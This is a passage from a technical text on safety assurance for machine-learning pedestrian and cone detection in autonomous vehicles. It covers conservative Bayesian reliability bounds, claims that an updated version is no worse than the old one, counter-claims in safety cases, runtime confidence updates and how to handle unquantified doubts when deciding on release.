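A safety contract holds only under its assumptions, so the argument also has to cover what happens when they fail. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, combine three opinions: that the assumptions hold, that the system meets its guarantees when they do, and that it meets them when they don't. For ordinary probabilities, this is the same kind of weighted sum as for miss rates in different conditions:

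P(success) = P(A) × P(success | A) + P(not A) × P(success | not A).

Suppose the lens is clean in 98% of night encounters, and the network and monitor succeed in 96% of those but in only 50% of encounters with a dirty lens. The overall failure rate is 4.9%, just within the 5% limit. If the lens is clean in only 95% of encounters, the failure rate rises to 6.3%. The developer could therefore miss the contract's target by overestimating how often owners clean their cars, even if the network doesn't change. A monitor that detects a dirty lens and hands control to the driver would raise the 50% success rate.

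### Stating only the beliefs one can defend

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the test results. This gives the probability that the network's failure rate is within the limit, which a classical test doesn't provide. The prior is hard to specify because few engineers can honestly say how likely they think each possible failure rate is for a new network.

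In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors fit these beliefs. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*).

Suppose the claim is that a system fails in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters. Before the test, the assessor is willing to state just one belief: with probability θ, the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The worst case puts all of θ at exactly 1 in 10,000, and the rest just above 1 in 1,000, where the system breaks the limit but has the best chance of passing. After n encounters without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

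θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ],

with ε = 0.0001 and b = 0.001. For 95% confidence, the test needs 3,270 encounters without a failure if θ is 50%, 1,731 if it is 80%, and 830 if it is 90%. The zero-failure bound required 2,995 without any prior belief. A weak belief therefore saves nothing, and a strong one saves a lot but needs strong evidence of its own.

The result is conservative only for the beliefs and the claim used in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst-case prior for one claim may not be the worst case for another. The method also can't correct a value of θ that the assessor set too high.

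It doesn't remove the problem of dependent observations either, unless the assessor includes it. Salako and Zhao use a model with two parameters, the failure rate x and the probability λ that one failure follows another. The chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If x is 5% and failures are independent, a system passes 59 tests in a row about 5% of the time. If λ is 50% instead, it passes them all about 20% of the time. If λ is 100%, a failing system keeps failing and a working one keeps working, so 59 tests provide no more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

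### Believing that the new version is no worse

Developers usually replace a version that has already been in use, and they have reasons to believe that the replacement is at least as safe. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how conservative Bayesian inference can use this belief. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, extended the work to more general claims of improvement.

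Suppose the old version has handled 2,000 encounters without a failure, and the assessor is 50% confident that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, each encounter of the old version counts fully towards the new one, because in the worst case the two have the same failure rate. The required 3,270 encounters can therefore come from either version.

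If the assessor has only a probability φ that the new version is no worse, the worst case looks different. The old version never fails, the new one is just above the limit, and the old record reveals nothing about it. For n old and m new encounters without a failure, the odds in favour of the claim are then at least

(θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)ⁿ⁺ᵐ / [(1 − φ)(1 − b)ᵐ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ⁺ᵐ].

A confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, which gives the following figures.

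| Probability that the new version is no worse | New encounters needed without a failure | Saved compared with 3,270 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,270 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 1,446 | 1,824 |
| 95% | 2,002 | 1,268 |
| 90% | 2,526 | 744 |
| 80% | 3,365 | None |

The comparison with 3,270 assumes that an assessor without the old record would have the same 50% belief about the new version itself. At 80%, the old record no longer helps, and the assessor would do better to test the new version as if it had no predecessor.

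Wrongly assuming that an update is no worse is dangerous if it justifies a shorter test. Suppose retraining has introduced a new weakness, and the new version's failure rate is just over 1 in 1,000. It would pass a test of 1,270 encounters about 28% of the time, but would pass the full test of 3,270 only about 4% of the time. An update can introduce new misses even when it lowers the total, so evidence for "no worse" should include a paired comparison of the old and new versions in every condition that matters, as well as a description of what the developers improved.

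In the night example, the retrained network's predecessor missed 12% of pedestrians, so believing that the new network is no worse doesn't help show that it meets a 5% limit. Claims of improvement are more useful for small updates to a system that already has a good record.

A weaker second claim can also help. Strigini (2025) asks in workshop slides why regulators want evidence for an accident probability of 10⁻⁴ from a maker who claims to have proved 10⁻⁷. If the maker is 99% sure of the proof and knows nothing else, a cautious estimate of the chance of an accident on the first mission is about 1 in 100, because nothing limits the probability if the proof is wrong. If the maker is also sure that the probability can't exceed 10⁻⁴, the estimate falls to about 1 in a million. The benefit is greatest at release, when field evidence is scarcest, and fades as the system accumulates safe missions.

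### Counter-claims and how to resolve them

Many doubts cannot be quantified, because there are no counts or defensible priors for them. Safety engineers can record these doubts in the safety case as counter-claims (also called defeaters), each challenging a particular claim, piece of evidence or step in the reasoning. A useful counter-claim is specific enough to check, such as "The annotators overlooked people whom the network also missed", rather than "The data may have problems". Writing counter-claims also helps engineers avoid collecting only evidence that supports the case.

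Burton and Herd use a 2011 scheme by Hawkins and colleagues to decide when a doubt is settled. The team has to give grounds for thinking the disputed assertion is probably true, identify the doubts that remain, and show that they are too small to cause concern.

The third condition is easy to skip. Suppose a second group of annotators, who also have lidar data, checks 500 of the 1,000 night encounters and finds two more pedestrians that the first annotators, the network and the monitor all missed. The upper limit on the rate of such misses is then about 1.3%. Added to the 4.3% limit from the test, it gives 5.6%, which is above the target. Adding two upper limits is cautious, but the counter-claim isn't resolved yet. The obvious remedy is to relabel the other 500 encounters and count again.

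A team can resolve a counter-claim by refuting it with evidence, fixing the problem and testing the fix, or narrowing the original claim so that the objection no longer applies. A manager's approval does not resolve it, so if the company accepts the doubt and goes ahead, the safety case should keep the counter-claim open and record who accepted the doubt and why.

The share of counter-claims eliminated is a poor measure of confidence in a claim. Herd and Burton describe a method by Goodenough and colleagues in which a claim with five counter-claims, three of them eliminated, gets a score of 3/5. They warn that this doesn't mean 60% confidence. The two remaining counter-claims might be trivial, or either might defeat the claim. A team could also raise its score by inventing counter-claims that are easy to eliminate.

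### Updating confidence during operation

A doubt that the team resolved before release can return if roads, clothing or cameras change. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, therefore attaches safety performance indicators to claims in the safety case. Each indicator compares a measurement from operation with a threshold, and a violation counts against the claim.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use such indicators to update an opinion while the system runs. Their example is a YOLOv8 network that detects traffic cones at roadworks in a simulator. Before operation, it had detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives an opinion of (0.9558, 0.0434, 0.0008). Herd and Heinemann added some uncertainty by hand because they knew little about the quality of the dataset.

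During the drive, software examines the frames in windows of ten. A frame violates the indicator if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. A window with nine good frames and one violation produces an opinion with belief 0.75, disbelief 0.083 and uncertainty 0.167. The software merges this with the existing opinion as additional evidence, which reduces uncertainty. As a penalty, it then moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the window's disbelief.

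In an ordinary count, adding nine successes and that one failure would leave the original 95.7% detection rate almost unchanged. With the penalty, a belief of 0.95 would drop by about 0.08 at once, then recover slowly over later windows without violations. The researchers chose this asymmetry because a violation may need a quick response, while a window without one is only weak evidence of safety.

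In one simulated drive, repeated violations lowered both belief in the claim and uncertainty about it. In a drive without violations, belief rose. After a short night drive, considerable uncertainty remained because the software had processed too few frames.

The penalty makes the result an alarm level instead of a probability. If every window contained one bad frame, belief would keep falling, even if the safety contract allowed one bad frame in ten. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent. At ten frames per second, 2,000 frames from just over three minutes on one easy stretch of road would reduce an uncertainty of 0.1 to about 0.001, which is more than such limited evidence can justify. The researchers plan to model the correlation between windows.

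The simulator also supplies the true position of every cone, which a car on the road doesn't have. A real indicator would have to use a substitute, such as disagreement between camera and radar, and wouldn't detect objects that both miss. The method is therefore most convincing for simulation and supervised trials. In a fleet, it would probably serve to alert safety managers, who can then restrict the cars or collect new data. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set period, to keep the system from switching back and forth. For a severe violation, that delay would defeat the purpose of the immediate penalty.

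### Does a number make the judgement better?

Critics object that numerical confidence makes an opinion look more precise than it is. The 98.76% in the earlier example has four digits, but it depends on a representativeness figure that somebody made up. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes technical guidance that omitted models for predicting software reliability from development data, because available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Burton and Herd concede that the inputs to confidence calculations are themselves uncertain and subjective. They also warn that each confidence figure may need another figure for the confidence in it, without end.

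The objection is weaker against statistics from actual tests. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends probabilistic testing but notes that extremely high reliability is hard to show this way. A miss rate with a sound confidence interval depends much less on personal judgement than a score for how "representative" a dataset is.

Defenders of numerical confidence can reply that assessments rely on judgement with or without numbers. An assessor who writes that the data is "sufficiently representative" has made the same guess as one who enters 0.99. Nobody can calculate the effect of an error in the wording, but anyone can change 0.99 to 0.999 and see how the verdict changes. Conservative Bayesian inference has the further advantage that it requires only beliefs the assessor can defend.

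These replies justify using the numbers to find out which doubts matter, but not giving the whole safety case a single confidence score, since a score of 97% could hide an untested assumption on which the whole case depends. Burton and Herd likewise conclude that a safety case needs both measured and qualitative arguments. A sensible rule is to give the source of every figure and mark every input that came from judgement alone.

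### Taking an unquantified doubt into the release decision

Leaving a doubt out of the calculation because it has no number has the same effect as setting it to zero. The team can instead work out how bad the truth would have to be to break the target. In the night example, the upper limit on the failure rate is 4.3%. Suppose a share q of encounters on the road involves pedestrians of a kind missing from the tests, and the system fails in every one of them. The 5% limit then requires

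0.043(1 − q) + q ≤ 0.05,

so q can be at most about 0.7%. The team no longer has to guess how well the network detects people it has never been tested on. It has to show that such encounters are rarer than about 7 in 1,000. If it can't, it has four options.

Restricting the ODD works when the doubt concerns a condition that the car can recognise and avoid. If the recordings cover lit streets well and unlit roads badly, the maker can bar the car from unlit roads. This restriction needs evidence too, because the car must reliably detect where the street lights end. It would not resolve doubts about wrong labels, which also affect the results for lit streets. Burton and Herd consider it essential to restrict the complexity of the environment wherever a convincing argument cannot be made for the full range of conditions.

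An additional control is the better choice when the condition is unavoidable but another component isn't subject to the same uncertainty. For example, a radar that can stop the car for any obstacle doesn't depend on which pedestrians were in the camera's training data. Testers still have to measure how many of the camera's misses the radar catches and look for causes that would make both sensors fail.

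The team should gather more data when it knows what evidence would settle the doubt and can obtain it in reasonable time. To support the 0.7% limit at 95% confidence, the team would need about 410 independent, representative encounters with no pedestrian of an untested kind. If the data has to come from public roads, a trained driver should supervise the car, because otherwise the company would be testing its product's safety on other road users.

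Refusing release is right if the possible harm is severe and none of the other options reduces it enough. It is also right if the team can't describe any result that would change its mind, because further testing would then only postpone the decision. Commercial pressure makes refusing hard, so the company should agree on the conditions for refusal before the results arrive.

The decision can change later. In the process Burton and Herd propose, field observations that reduce uncertainty can justify looser restrictions after a new assessment, while contradictory evidence can lead to tighter restrictions or withdrawal. A reasonable first release might allow the night car only on lit streets, with the radar control active. In the safety case, the team would list unlit roads as an open doubt and record how many encounters it needs there and who can lift the restriction.
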